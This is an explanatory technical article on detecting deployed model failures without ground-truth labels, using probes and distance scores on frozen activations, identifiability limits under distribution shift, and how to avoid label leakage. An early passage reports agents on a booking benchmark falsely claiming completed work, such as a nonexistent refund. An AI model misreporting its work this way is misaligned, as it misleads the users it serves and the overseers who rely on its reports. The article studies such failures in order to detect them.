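# Detecting model failure in deployment from frozen internal features, without ground-truth labels

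## What an instability signal is, and what is known when the model is live

Failure detection in deployment means working out whether a machine-learning model in use has given a wrong output, whether a task is going badly, or whether accuracy has dropped over a whole batch of data. During development, the builders can count the model's mistakes because they have the correct answers, but they mostly do not have them once the model is in use. One family of methods instead takes the numbers that a trained neural network computes on the way to its output and turns them into a score that should be higher when the model is failing.

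An airline booking agent shows why such a score would be useful. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) recorded language-model agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with booking tools serves a simulated customer. In one run, an agent asked to change a reservation looked up the customer's details, called the tool that hands the conversation to a human, and ended politely. No tool returned an error, but the reservation was unchanged. The benchmark counts the run as a failure because it checks the final state of the booking database, not the wording of the conversation.

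Some agents go further and report work they never did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reported a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Of 1,730 failed runs on the successor benchmark τ²-bench, 616 ended with a false claim of this kind. Advani also gave the transcripts to five language models and asked them to judge whether the task was done. None exceeded 0.65 on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving some of them the full task specification did not help.

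### The parts of a monitor

An input x can be an image, a question, or the full context an agent has at one step. A *frozen feature extractor* is a trained network, or part of one, whose weights stay fixed while the monitor reads from it. Running the network on x produces a vector of numbers at each layer, called the *activation* or hidden state h. For the booking agent above, h has 8,192 entries and comes from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the agent acts.

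An *instability signal* is a function s that maps h to a single number s(h), meant to rise when the model is failing or about to fail. The monitor raises an alarm when s(h) exceeds a threshold t. Some signals use the model's outputs instead of h. The simplest is *output confidence*, the highest probability the model assigns to any answer, and a low value is the warning. The *downstream outcome* is what eventually happened, such as whether a reservation was changed. *External ground truth* is the correct answer or true outcome obtained from a source outside the model, here the database.

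The function s can be a fixed formula or a trained one. A *probe* is a small trained model, often linear, that reads one quantity from frozen activations. Researchers have mostly used probes to find out how a network encodes concepts such as syntax or toxicity, as *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (2025) describes, and failure monitoring borrows the tool. The usual recipe appears in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025): run the model on many prompts, store the activations, attach a label to each case, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, do this for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their probe is a logistic regression,

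s(h) = σ(w · (h − m)/d + b),

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of each activation dimension in the fitting data, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

### Fitting, calibrating and live use

Ground-truth labels can be missing in live use for several reasons. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) mentions a shortage of experts to provide them, outcomes that nobody can observe (how a patient would have fared under another treatment), and outcomes that arrive much later (whether an offender reoffends). Builders therefore use labels only before deployment, to fit the function s and calibrate the threshold t. Both then stay fixed as new inputs come in.

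For the booking agent, fitting means computing the mean and spread of activations over *trusted runs*, which are runs known to have succeeded. These runs supply the *reference set*, the stored normal cases that the monitor compares new ones with, and s measures how far a step's activations lie from the mean. To calibrate, Naagarajan and Streif score each trusted run against a reference that leaves that run out. In their main results, they set t so that 10% of trusted runs would raise an alarm. The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues instead tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's batch of data has fallen too far. It first learns from labelled examples how output signals such as confidence relate to correctness, then compares estimated accuracy on the user's data with that on a labelled test set, which is also estimated.

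| Stage | Outcome labels in general | Booking agent (Naagarajan and Streif) | Suitability filter (Pouget and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | All, some or none | Trusted runs only | Held-out examples, each marked right or wrong |
| Calibrating | All, some or none | Trusted runs, each scored with itself left out | A separate labelled test set as the point of comparison |
| Live use | None | New runs, outcome unknown | An unlabelled batch from the user |

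Labels become available after the event, when somebody learns what happened and checks the alarms against it. *Label separation* is the rule that labels may help to fit or test a signal, using separate data for each, but never to compute it live. *Leakage* is information in the signal or its evaluation that would not be available in real use.

### How much ground truth is missing

"Label-free" covers quite different situations. In the easiest, developers have plenty of labelled failures and lack labels only in live use. For example, Mahato and Ren's probe was trained on robot steps labelled as occurring shortly before a failure, but once fitted it needs only the current activation.

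Developers often have only runs that are known to have succeeded. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that takes 1.7 seconds to fit on healthy runs alone and then scores each step of a new run in about 200 microseconds. The booking-agent monitor also works from successful runs. It is described as label-free and uses no failure labels, but someone still had to establish that the trusted runs succeeded, which is a kind of outcome label. Successful runs can also be scarce. When Naagarajan and Streif ran the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 50 runs, too few to build a reference from.

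In the most extreme case, the developer has no outcome labels and derives the training target from the model's own answers. A developer can ask a model the same question several times, measure how much the answers disagree in meaning, and train a probe to predict that disagreement from the activations of a single pass. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists such "semantic entropy probes" among earlier methods. Because the training uses no information about which answers are correct, using the probe to detect errors assumes that disagreement goes with error, and this assumption needs a separate test on labelled data.

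The activations do not determine which of these situations applies. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), a study of driving video, used the same 1,024 frozen features per clip for both a novelty score computed without labels and a logistic probe trained on whether a clip deserved human review. The probe was a diagnostic to test whether the features held information about which clips deserved review.

### Four things called instability

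A model's answer may change when someone repeats the question or alters it slightly. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each prompt with some randomness switched on and computed their entropy,

U = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the five that gave answer a. With natural logarithms, five identical answers score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.50 and five different answers score 1.61. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) takes the randomness out and varies the wording instead: the model answers several paraphrases, and the measure is the share that agree with the most common answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds the rate at which paraphrasing turns a right answer into a wrong one. Computing that rate requires the right answer, so it can describe a model in testing but cannot run live. The robot version,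 which Mahato and Ren use as a baseline, jitters the camera image and measures how much the chosen actions vary. All these measures start from a single input, and all of them cost extra runs of the model.

Distance from normal is a separate signal, because a model can give the same answer every time to an input unlike anything in its reference set. The score s(h) measures how far the activation h lies from stored normal activations, for instance from their mean or from the nearest few. Each score covers one input or one step. The booking-agent monitor scores a whole run by its highest step score, so a single odd step is enough to flag the run.

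Chen and colleagues use the word for upheaval within one run. A language model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens at every step t, and they compute

I_t = D_t + λH_t,

where D_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current distribution and the previous one (0 if they are identical, log 2 at most), H_t is the entropy of the current one, and λ is set to 1. The run's score is the highest I_t it reaches. On school mathematics problems this peak predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Timing mattered as well, since early peaks often preceded a correct answer and late ones more often a failure, so a change of course is not a fault in itself. Their signal needs only output probabilities. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, follow the hidden states themselves as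 they evolve during generation. Some apparent upheaval comes from the way of taking the reading, though. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe applied to the latest token alone jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, while readings that pooled the tokens so far gave a steady curve.

The remaining sense concerns how many samples are arranged relative to one another. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures this for one representation at one moment. It splits the activation's coordinates at random into two halves, computes the distance between every pair of samples within each half, and takes the rank correlation of the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. A value near 1 means that the two halves give nearly the same geometry. To measure change over time, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) embeds the same texts with a model before and after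 further training and takes 1 minus the rank correlation between the old and new pairwise distances. Both calculations need a set of samples, and neither evaluates a single prediction. A frozen network gives the same geometry for the same texts every time, so drift on a fixed set of texts points to a change in the model, while drift on fresh data may come from the data.

Accuracy estimates also apply to a batch as a whole, so an estimate can be exactly right without identifying any misclassified input. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) defines the error rate in the field with a formula that contains the true class of every radar echo, which the operator cannot observe. The estimator must therefore approximate the rate from unlabelled echoes, the trained detector and data from the training stage.

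### Why monitors use frozen features

A monitor that only reads activations does not change the model's behaviour. Mahato and Ren never update the robot policy, and until someone acts on an alarm, the arm moves as it would without the probe.

Using activations also takes little extra compute, because the model produces them anyway. Scoring a run of the airline or retail agent took between 0.35 and 1.14 milliseconds on one processor core, with no further call to the model. Sampling five answers requires the model to generate each one.

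A distance from stored activations is meaningful only if the network that produced them is still the one in use, because retraining changes the coordinates. Freezing also protects the features from bad labels. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, in image models, features extracted once stay identical however many training labels are wrong. The errors damage only the match between labels and features, though this can still spoil a probe trained on them.

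Instability signals computed from internal features require access to the model's internals. Many language models reach their users through an interface that returns only text, so those users can only use signals computed from outputs.

### Measuring a signal on ten cases

Suppose a monitor has scored ten cases and the outcomes have since come in. Two failed.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
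|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | fail | ok | ok | fail | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |

With the threshold at 0.60, the monitor raises four alarms. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, here 2 of 2. The *false-positive rate* is the share of successes that trigger one, here 2 of 8. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real failures, here 2 of 4. With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor misses one of the failures and still raises both false alarms.

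AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Two failures and eight successes make 16 pairs. The failure at 0.95 scores higher than all 8 successes and the one at 0.70 scores higher than 6, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Papers that predict correctness, such as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), instead measure the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, which is equivalent if the order of the scores is reversed.

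AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each failure's place in the ranking. Here the failures rank first and fourth, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the AUPRC is 0.75. A random ranking gets an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, but its AUPRC is about equal to the share of failures, here 0.2, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. If each success appeared ten times, so that 2 of 82 cases failed, AUROC would stay at 0.875, but AUPRC would drop to 0.55 and precision at the 0.60 threshold would fall from 50% to 9%.

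The same arithmetic applies to real monitors. One version of the booking-agent monitor caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate. Its precision was 0.98 on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did.

A *risk-coverage curve* suits a system that can decline to answer or pass a case to a person. The system accepts cases in order of score, lowest first. Coverage is the share of cases accepted so far, and risk is the share of those that are failures. Arana and colleagues plot a version with accuracy in place of risk. In the example, risk is 0 up to 60% coverage, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and finally 2/10. The average over the ten steps is the area under the curve, 0.058. Even a perfect ranking, with both failures last, would have an area of 0.031, because the system has to accept every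 case at full coverage. The *excess area*, or e-AURC, subtracts this minimum and is 0.027 here. Lower is better, and a random ranking of these ten cases would have an average excess area of about 0.17.

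## What unlabelled data can and cannot say about failure

Every measure in the ten-case example needed the outcomes. While a model is live, a monitor has only the labelled data from development, the new inputs, and whatever the frozen network computes from them. Whether that is enough to work out the model's accuracy depends on how the true labels relate to the new inputs, which the monitor cannot observe.

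### Two worlds with the same activations

Suppose a mail filter sorts messages into wanted and junk, and it lets through newsletters, which make up 30% of the mail. In world A, readers want their newsletters, and the filter sorts every message correctly. In world B, the same messages arrive, but readers have come to regard newsletters as junk, so the filter's accuracy is 70% instead of 100%.

The network's inputs and weights are the same in both worlds, so each message has the same activations h, confidence and score s(h) in both. A monitor that raised an alarm on every newsletter would be perfect in world B, but in world A all its alarms would be false, and they would cover 30% of the mail. More unlabelled messages would not help to tell the worlds apart, but having a reader check ten random messages probably would, because in world B the chance that the ten include no error is 0.7¹⁰, or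 about 3%.

### The identifiability result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabelled data do not, in general, determine a model's accuracy. Let p_old(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and true labels in the development data, p_new(x) the distribution of inputs in deployment, and p_new(y | x) the probability that a new input x has the true label y. A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited supply of the available kinds of data would leave only one possible value for it. Without further assumptions, accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if p_old(x, y) and p_new(x) together allow only one p_new(y | x).

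The accuracy of a classifier f on new data is

accuracy = average over new inputs x of p_new(f(x) | x),

that is, the average chance that its answer is the true label. The monitor knows f and the inputs, so p_new(y | x) is the only unknown. If just one version of it fits the data, putting that version into the formula gives the accuracy.

Now suppose that two versions fit, p and p′, and that there are two labels, 0 and 1. The versions differ on some inputs that actually occur. Construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever p gives label 1 a higher chance than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower chance. On all of these inputs the classifier is wrong more often under p. Its overall error is therefore higher under p, by

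average over new inputs x of |p(1 | x) − p′(1 | x)|,

which is more than zero. The same data are compatible with two different accuracies, and no method can tell which is right. In the mail example the difference is 1 for newsletters and 0 for all other messages, which gives the gap of 0.30.

The proof chooses the classifier to suit the two versions. For a given classifier, the changes could cancel, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong, leaving its accuracy unchanged. So the theorem rules out a method that works for every classifier and every shift, but it does not show that accuracy is unknowable for every deployed model.

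Results from 2026 carry the same limit over to other tasks. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, considers a detector that must tell two conditions apart using only scores that a fixed function computes from the inputs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two conditions, is at most

½(1 + δ),

where δ is the total-variation distance between the two input distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). With δ = 0 the best detector is a coin flip. Sanderink tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Pooled over 10,000 images, the scores detected corrupted pictures with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, AUROC was exactly 0.500.

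*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible labels and must include the true one at a set rate for every class. It constructs two worlds with the same labelled development data and the same new inputs. One class occurs in region B of the input space in both worlds, but also occurs in region A in only one of them. A rule that uses no new labels behaves identically in both worlds. To meet the required rate in the world where the class occurs in region A, the rule must often list the class there, and those entries are useless in the other world. More unlabelled inputs would describe the regions more precisely, but would not help determine whether the class occurs in region A.

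Using the model's own predictions as substitute labels does not solve this problem. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) points out that a label computed from the input carries no information beyond the input. The same is true of activations, which are also computed from the input.

### Which shifts show in the features

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Three pure types of shift differ in what stays fixed between the two datasets.

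| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Does it show in features? | Is accuracy identifiable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, p(x) | Labels given inputs, p(y given x) | Yes, if the network preserves the difference | Yes, if the old data cover the new inputs |
| Label shift | Class frequencies, p(y) | Inputs within each class, p(x given y) | Yes, if the classes look different | Yes, if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent |
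| Concept shift | Labels given inputs, p(y given x) | Inputs, p(x) | No | No |

For the mail filter, more newsletters in December would be covariate shift if readers' opinion of each message stayed the same. A rise in the share of junk would be label shift if each kind of mail looked the same as before. World B is concept shift. Real changes can combine these types. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a monitor without labels can detect a change in both inputs and labels, because the inputs move, but cannot detect a change in the labels alone.

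If we know the type of shift, we can estimate the new error rate by reweighting the model's errors on the old labelled data. Under covariate shift, each old case gets the weight p_new(x)/p_old(x), and under label shift it gets p_new(y)/p_old(y). Garg and colleagues use overlapping bell curves to show that the two assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in the development data were ill. The test was positive for 300 of them and for nobody who was healthy. The model predicts illness whenever the test is positive, so it missed 200 ill people, an error rate of 20%. In deployment, 510 of 1,000 people test positive.

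- Under covariate shift, a negative test means what it did before, so 2 in 7 people with a negative test are ill. That makes 140 of 490, and the error rate has fallen to 14%.
- Under label shift, the test still catches 60% of ill people. The 510 positives then imply 850 ill people, of whom the model misses 340, and the error rate has risen to 34%.

Nothing in the unlabelled data favours either reading.

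In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) created artificial label shift and concept shift in ten datasets. Their model, TabPFN, is a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table using labelled examples supplied alongside them. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains only the model's last layers to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still classifying some labelled development cases correctly. It raises an alarm if the layers learn to do both unusually easily.

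The concept-shift test permuted the labels and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs, and the monitor detected that change. CALD detected label shift with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 on seven datasets, but its AUROC stayed below 0.60 on bank marketing and hospital readmission data, where the classes look much alike.

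### Harmless shifts and silent failures

A *harmless shift* changes the features without reducing accuracy. In a *silent failure*, accuracy falls but the features do not change. The pure case is concept shift, where the inputs stay the same, but a signal can also miss a drop in accuracy when the inputs do change.

Suppose that the correct label for each input stays the same, and let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Then

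drop in accuracy = P_new(M) − P_old(M),

the increase in the share of inputs that fall in M. Inputs can move a long way from one region that the model handles well to another without changing this number. A small movement into M lowers accuracy directly. A distance score responds to both kinds of movement and has no information about where M lies.

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one baseline both raised false alarms and missed real failures. This baseline was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from a mean, relative to the normal spread. On a shifted version of the Adult Income census data, it raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, it raised an alarm only 18% of the time when accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

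A correct alarm does not always reveal the cause of the failure. In *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, standard novelty scores separated batches containing new classes from clean batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but they barely separated new classes from familiar ones with altered lighting or colour (0.50 to 0.57). The distinction matters because an operator would need to add a class to fix the first problem and adjust the image normalisation to fix the second.

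### What each family of signals assumes

Since no signal works for every shift, each one relies on an assumption about how errors come about.

Distance scores assume that errors lie far from normal data. In Waterbirds, most training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The shift makes the rarer combinations more common. The classifier gets these pictures wrong more often, even though the training data include some like them. The assumption fails completely for the newsletters in world B, because they are ordinary mail.

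Many distance scores also learn from correct cases alone, as the booking-agent monitor does with its trusted runs. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised detector that sees true statements one at a time and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces a false one. They proved that this is impossible for most collections of possible truths. Suppose that either every whole number counts as true or every number except one does. After any finite list of true examples, a number that has not appeared may be the false one or may come later. They also proved that detection is always possible for countable collections if the detector also sees false statements labelled as such. The impossibility result applies to a detector that must succeed in every possible world, so a monitor that tolerates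 some mistakes can still be useful.

Probes rely on errors leaving a readable trace in the activations, and on that trace looking the same in deployment as in the fitting data. An error may leave no trace if the world changes but the input doesn't. Suppose a language model is asked who holds a certain office, in a prompt that contains no date. It gives the same name with the same activations before and after an election replaces the officeholder, but only the earlier answer is right. A trace can also be specific to the fitting data, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports for detectors that read a language model's internal representations.

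Signals based on disagreement assume that right answers agree and wrong ones vary. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, and five identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like five identical right ones. Two separately trained models can also share a mistake. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates the error rate from how often two such models disagree. The estimate was off by an average of about 5 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, 18 on Amazon reviews and 24 on digits from other collections. CALD uses a different form of disagreement, assuming that it is easier to make a model contradict its own predictions where it is failing. On a bank marketing dataset, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, which Nguyen and colleagues class as harmless, but CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time.

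### Why a signal can still be useful

The obvious reply is that deployment shifts are not arbitrary. Cameras age, customers change and hospitals buy new scanners, but nobody permutes the labels. Han and colleagues state explicitly that their result leaves room for guarantees when something links the old data to the new. Under label shift with two classes, for example, the error rate is

π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR,

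where π is the new share of positives, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, and the true- and false-positive rates carry over from development. In the screening example this gives 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.34. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version for populations made up of several groups, each with its own base rate. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) covers a wider family of shifts, on conditions that include every class still occurring in the new data.

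These guarantees can be relied on only if someone knows that the assumption holds. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to identify a model's error under covariate shift even when only selected cases were labelled, but notes that the covariate-shift assumption cannot be tested directly from the observable data.

There is also evidence that some signals work on natural shifts. Garg and colleagues propose an accuracy estimator that uses only the model's confidence. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its estimates were off by 0.8 points on average. When the new images showed subtypes of objects that were absent from training, the average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues tried raising an alarm only if CALD fired and the model's confidence had also dropped. This cut the average false alarm rate on seven harmless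 shifts from 50% to 17%, while detection on eight harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The rule would miss failures in an overconfident model, because its confidence would not drop.

The reply is therefore a claim about which shifts will occur in a particular deployment, and it needs evidence about that deployment. The developer has to compare the signal with outcomes on shifts that resemble the expected ones and were not used to tune it. The test should include harmless shifts, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every harmful one. The strongest evidence comes from a prospective test, in which the signal is fixed before the outcomes are known.

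Even a good record does not protect against a later concept shift, so the operator needs to keep receiving some outcomes. In Sanderink's study of share rankings, pooled uncertainty scores identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55. An index built mainly from the model's realised results reached 0.72, but those results arrived 20 trading days late. If outcomes don't arrive on their own, the operator has to pay for labels. Han and colleagues' formula for prediction sets requires 57 labelled cases per class before the audit returns any finite threshold, given ten classes, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence. Halving the tolerated error in the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

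## Keeping labels and later information out of the signal

Leakage can occur when the developer fits the signal, splits the data, picks a layer or decides when in a run to read the activations. The signal then does better in the test than it will in live use.

### A formal definition of "label-free"

Naagarajan and Streif define the term for monitors like the one they built for the booking agent. Let B be the set of trusted runs, D(τ) the monitor's score for a run τ, t the threshold, and θ everything else that the developer fits. The monitor is *label-free* if

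θ = E(B), and t = the value that a share α of the scores in B exceed,

where E is the fitting procedure and α is the false-positive rate that the developer accepts on trusted runs. No failure label may enter any computation up to and including the one for t. To check a monitor against this definition, imagine changing the labels of all the development runs outside B: every fitted number should stay the same.

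The full monitor combines several signals: the activation distance, whether a tool returned an error, and how far the run's wording lies from that of trusted runs. It measures each signal s in standard deviations from its trusted mean and adds the results,

D(τ) = Σ (s(τ) − m_s)/d_s,

where m_s and d_s are the mean and standard deviation of s over B. A run that lies two standard deviations above the mean on activation distance, one above on wording, and at the mean on tool errors scores 3.

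This monitor is label-free because m_s, d_s and t depend only on B, and the weights are fixed at 1. If the developer instead chooses the weights that maximize AUROC on labelled runs, or takes even one gradient descent step on such an objective, the weights depend on the labels and the monitor no longer meets the definition. Tuning the weights on 144 failed and 21 successful runs raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.859 with equal weights to 0.862.

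The definition still relies on someone checking that the runs in B succeeded, and that check can be wrong. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by adding failed runs to the trusted set. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of activation distance went from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of the wording signal fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation reference averages over steps, and most steps of a failed run look normal. The wording reference has one vector per run, so each failed run adds its give-up message to the average. Activation distance may not tolerate failed runs as well for agents whose failures disturb most of their steps.

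### Dividing the data

A sound partition has four parts with labels available where needed, plus the live data.

| Part | What the developer does with it | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Trains the network, then freezes it | Whatever the task requires |
| Fitting | Builds the reference set or trains the probe, and compares layers and settings | All, successes only, or none |
| Calibration | Sets the threshold | Often successes only |
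| Test | Scores every case once, then compares the scores with outcomes | All, but only after scoring |
| Live use | Scores new cases as they arrive | None |

The probe should be fitted on data the network was not trained on, because networks usually make fewer mistakes on their own training data than on new data. A probe fitted on the training data would have few errors to learn from, and those might be unusual. Fitting and calibration data should also be separate, because a reference mean lies closer to the runs that produced it than to new runs. When Naagarajan and Streif scored 21 trusted runs against a reference that included them, activation distance reached an AUROC of 0.842. Leaving each run out of its own reference lowered this to 0.781. This leave-one-out method can substitute for a separate calibration set when successes are scarce.

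*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) shows how strict the last boundary can be. The study predicts whether a network's training will fail from measurements taken in its first few epochs (passes through the training data). It has 23,788 training runs with varied settings, such as learning rate and batch size. Before generating any data, the researchers fixed the accuracy below which a finished run counts as a failure. They set aside 20% of the settings before developing any predictor and scored them once, at the end. They used the other 80% for all comparisons of features and models. The same partition would suit a monitor that reads frozen activations, which this study did not use.

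### Listing what each component was fitted on

A monitor often has several fitted components, and a single "label-free" tag can hide differences between them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, a failure predictor for robot policies, publish a table that lists each component with its data. This version adds what their text says about the test runs:

| Component | Fitted on | Outcome labels | Refitted for a new robot or policy |
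|---|---|---|---|
| Projection that compresses the activations | All unlabelled runs from the same robot and policy, including test runs | No | Yes |
| Normalisation constants | Training runs from the original setting | No | No |
| Networks that output a failure probability | Training runs from the original setting | Yes | No |
| Threshold | Successful training runs from the original setting | Yes | No |

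The table shows that the successes used to set the threshold were also used to train the networks. New successes may therefore raise alarms more often than the chosen rate α suggests. Yang and colleagues treat α as an adjustable setting, not a guaranteed rate.

The projection is a less obvious case. It learns to compress and reconstruct activations without any outcome labels, but its training data include the test runs. Yang and colleagues call this *transductive*, meaning that the method uses the unlabelled test cases during fitting. An operator could do the same by collecting a batch of finished runs, refitting the projection with those runs included and then scoring them. A monitor that must stop a robot arm mid-movement cannot do this, because the rest of the run has not happened yet. Yang and colleagues note that fitting the projection on a separate pool of unlabelled runs would remove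 the problem.

### Related cases on both sides of a split

Consecutive steps of one run usually have similar activations, and in many datasets they all have the run's final outcome as their label. If a developer randomly splits steps between the fitting and test sets, a probe can score a test step correctly by matching it to its neighbour in the fitting set. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole runs to one set or the other before cutting them into windows of steps.

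Whole runs can be related too. Two X-rays of one patient share the same anatomy and often the same diagnosis, and two attempts at one task share its difficulty. The remedy is to keep all the cases from one patient, task or program in the same part of the split. A random split is still the right test for a monitor that will only see new runs of familiar tasks, but it gives little evidence of how well the monitor will work on unfamiliar ones.

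Repeated runs with the same settings or random seed can be near-copies. Naik and colleagues found 200 runs that appeared in two overlapping data exports. The two records were identical for 40 of these runs and had different measurements for the other 160, as can happen when the same computation runs twice on graphics processors. They removed one of the exports entirely. They identified duplicates by training settings because run numbers had been reused. Runs with similar but not identical settings are harder to remove. They concentrated part of their sampling near the border between success and failure, so some of the reserved settings are probably close to settings used in development. They suggest this partly explains how well their predictors do after a single epoch.

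### A probe that recognises only the task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent failed one of them once and the other nine times. Suppose a developer has many tasks like these, half of them easy (1 run in 10 fails) and half hard (9 in 10 fail), with 100 runs of each task. A probe detects only which task the agent is working on. It scores a run 1 if most of the runs of that task used to fit the probe failed, and 0 otherwise.

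On a random split, every test task also occurs in the fitting data, so runs of hard tasks score 1 and runs of easy tasks score 0. A failure comes from a hard task with probability 0.9, and a success comes from an easy task with probability 0.9. Counting ties as half, AUROC is

0.9 × 0.9 + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The probe has not learned failure rates for unseen tasks. Suppose it gives each new task the score of the training task with the most similar activations. If that similarity is unrelated to difficulty, hard and easy new tasks receive a score of 1 equally often, and the expected AUROC is 0.50.

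Similar tasks may well be similarly hard, though. If the probe correctly classifies the difficulty of 80% of new tasks, failures score 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and successes with probability 0.26, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 on unseen tasks. But all runs of one task get the same score, so AUROC within any single task is exactly 0.50. Holding out whole tasks removes memorised failure rates but leaves general cues to difficulty. To test whether a monitor can pick out the failing run from several attempts at one task, the developer has to compare the monitor's scores across those attempts.

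### Task difficulty and failing runs in agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this comparison on recorded runs. Published failure predictors for agents often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, usually pooled over many tasks. The researchers split the pooled figure into two parts,

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

A_within comes from pairs of a failed and a successful run by the same model on the same task, A_cross comes from all other failure-success pairs, and w is the share of pairs in the first group. In the main datasets w was never above 0.0007, and in four domains of τ²-bench it was at most 0.0016, so the pooled figure contains almost no information about runs of the same task.

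Their two largest datasets contain runs on programming tasks. One has 80,036 runs of the SWE-agent system by three Llama-3 models on 3,591 tasks, and the other has 67,074 runs by a single Qwen model on 6,306 tasks from SWE-rebench. The researchers built their own predictors from features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and text, and kept all runs of each task in either the fitting or the test data. They also tested EarlyEval and Automata, two predictors by other groups, and rebuilt Automata from its description.

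| Predictor | Dataset | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the same model on the same task | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Features of the first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Features of the first 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata, after 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Features of the first 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
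| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the first row never sees the current run, and it has the highest pooled score in the table.

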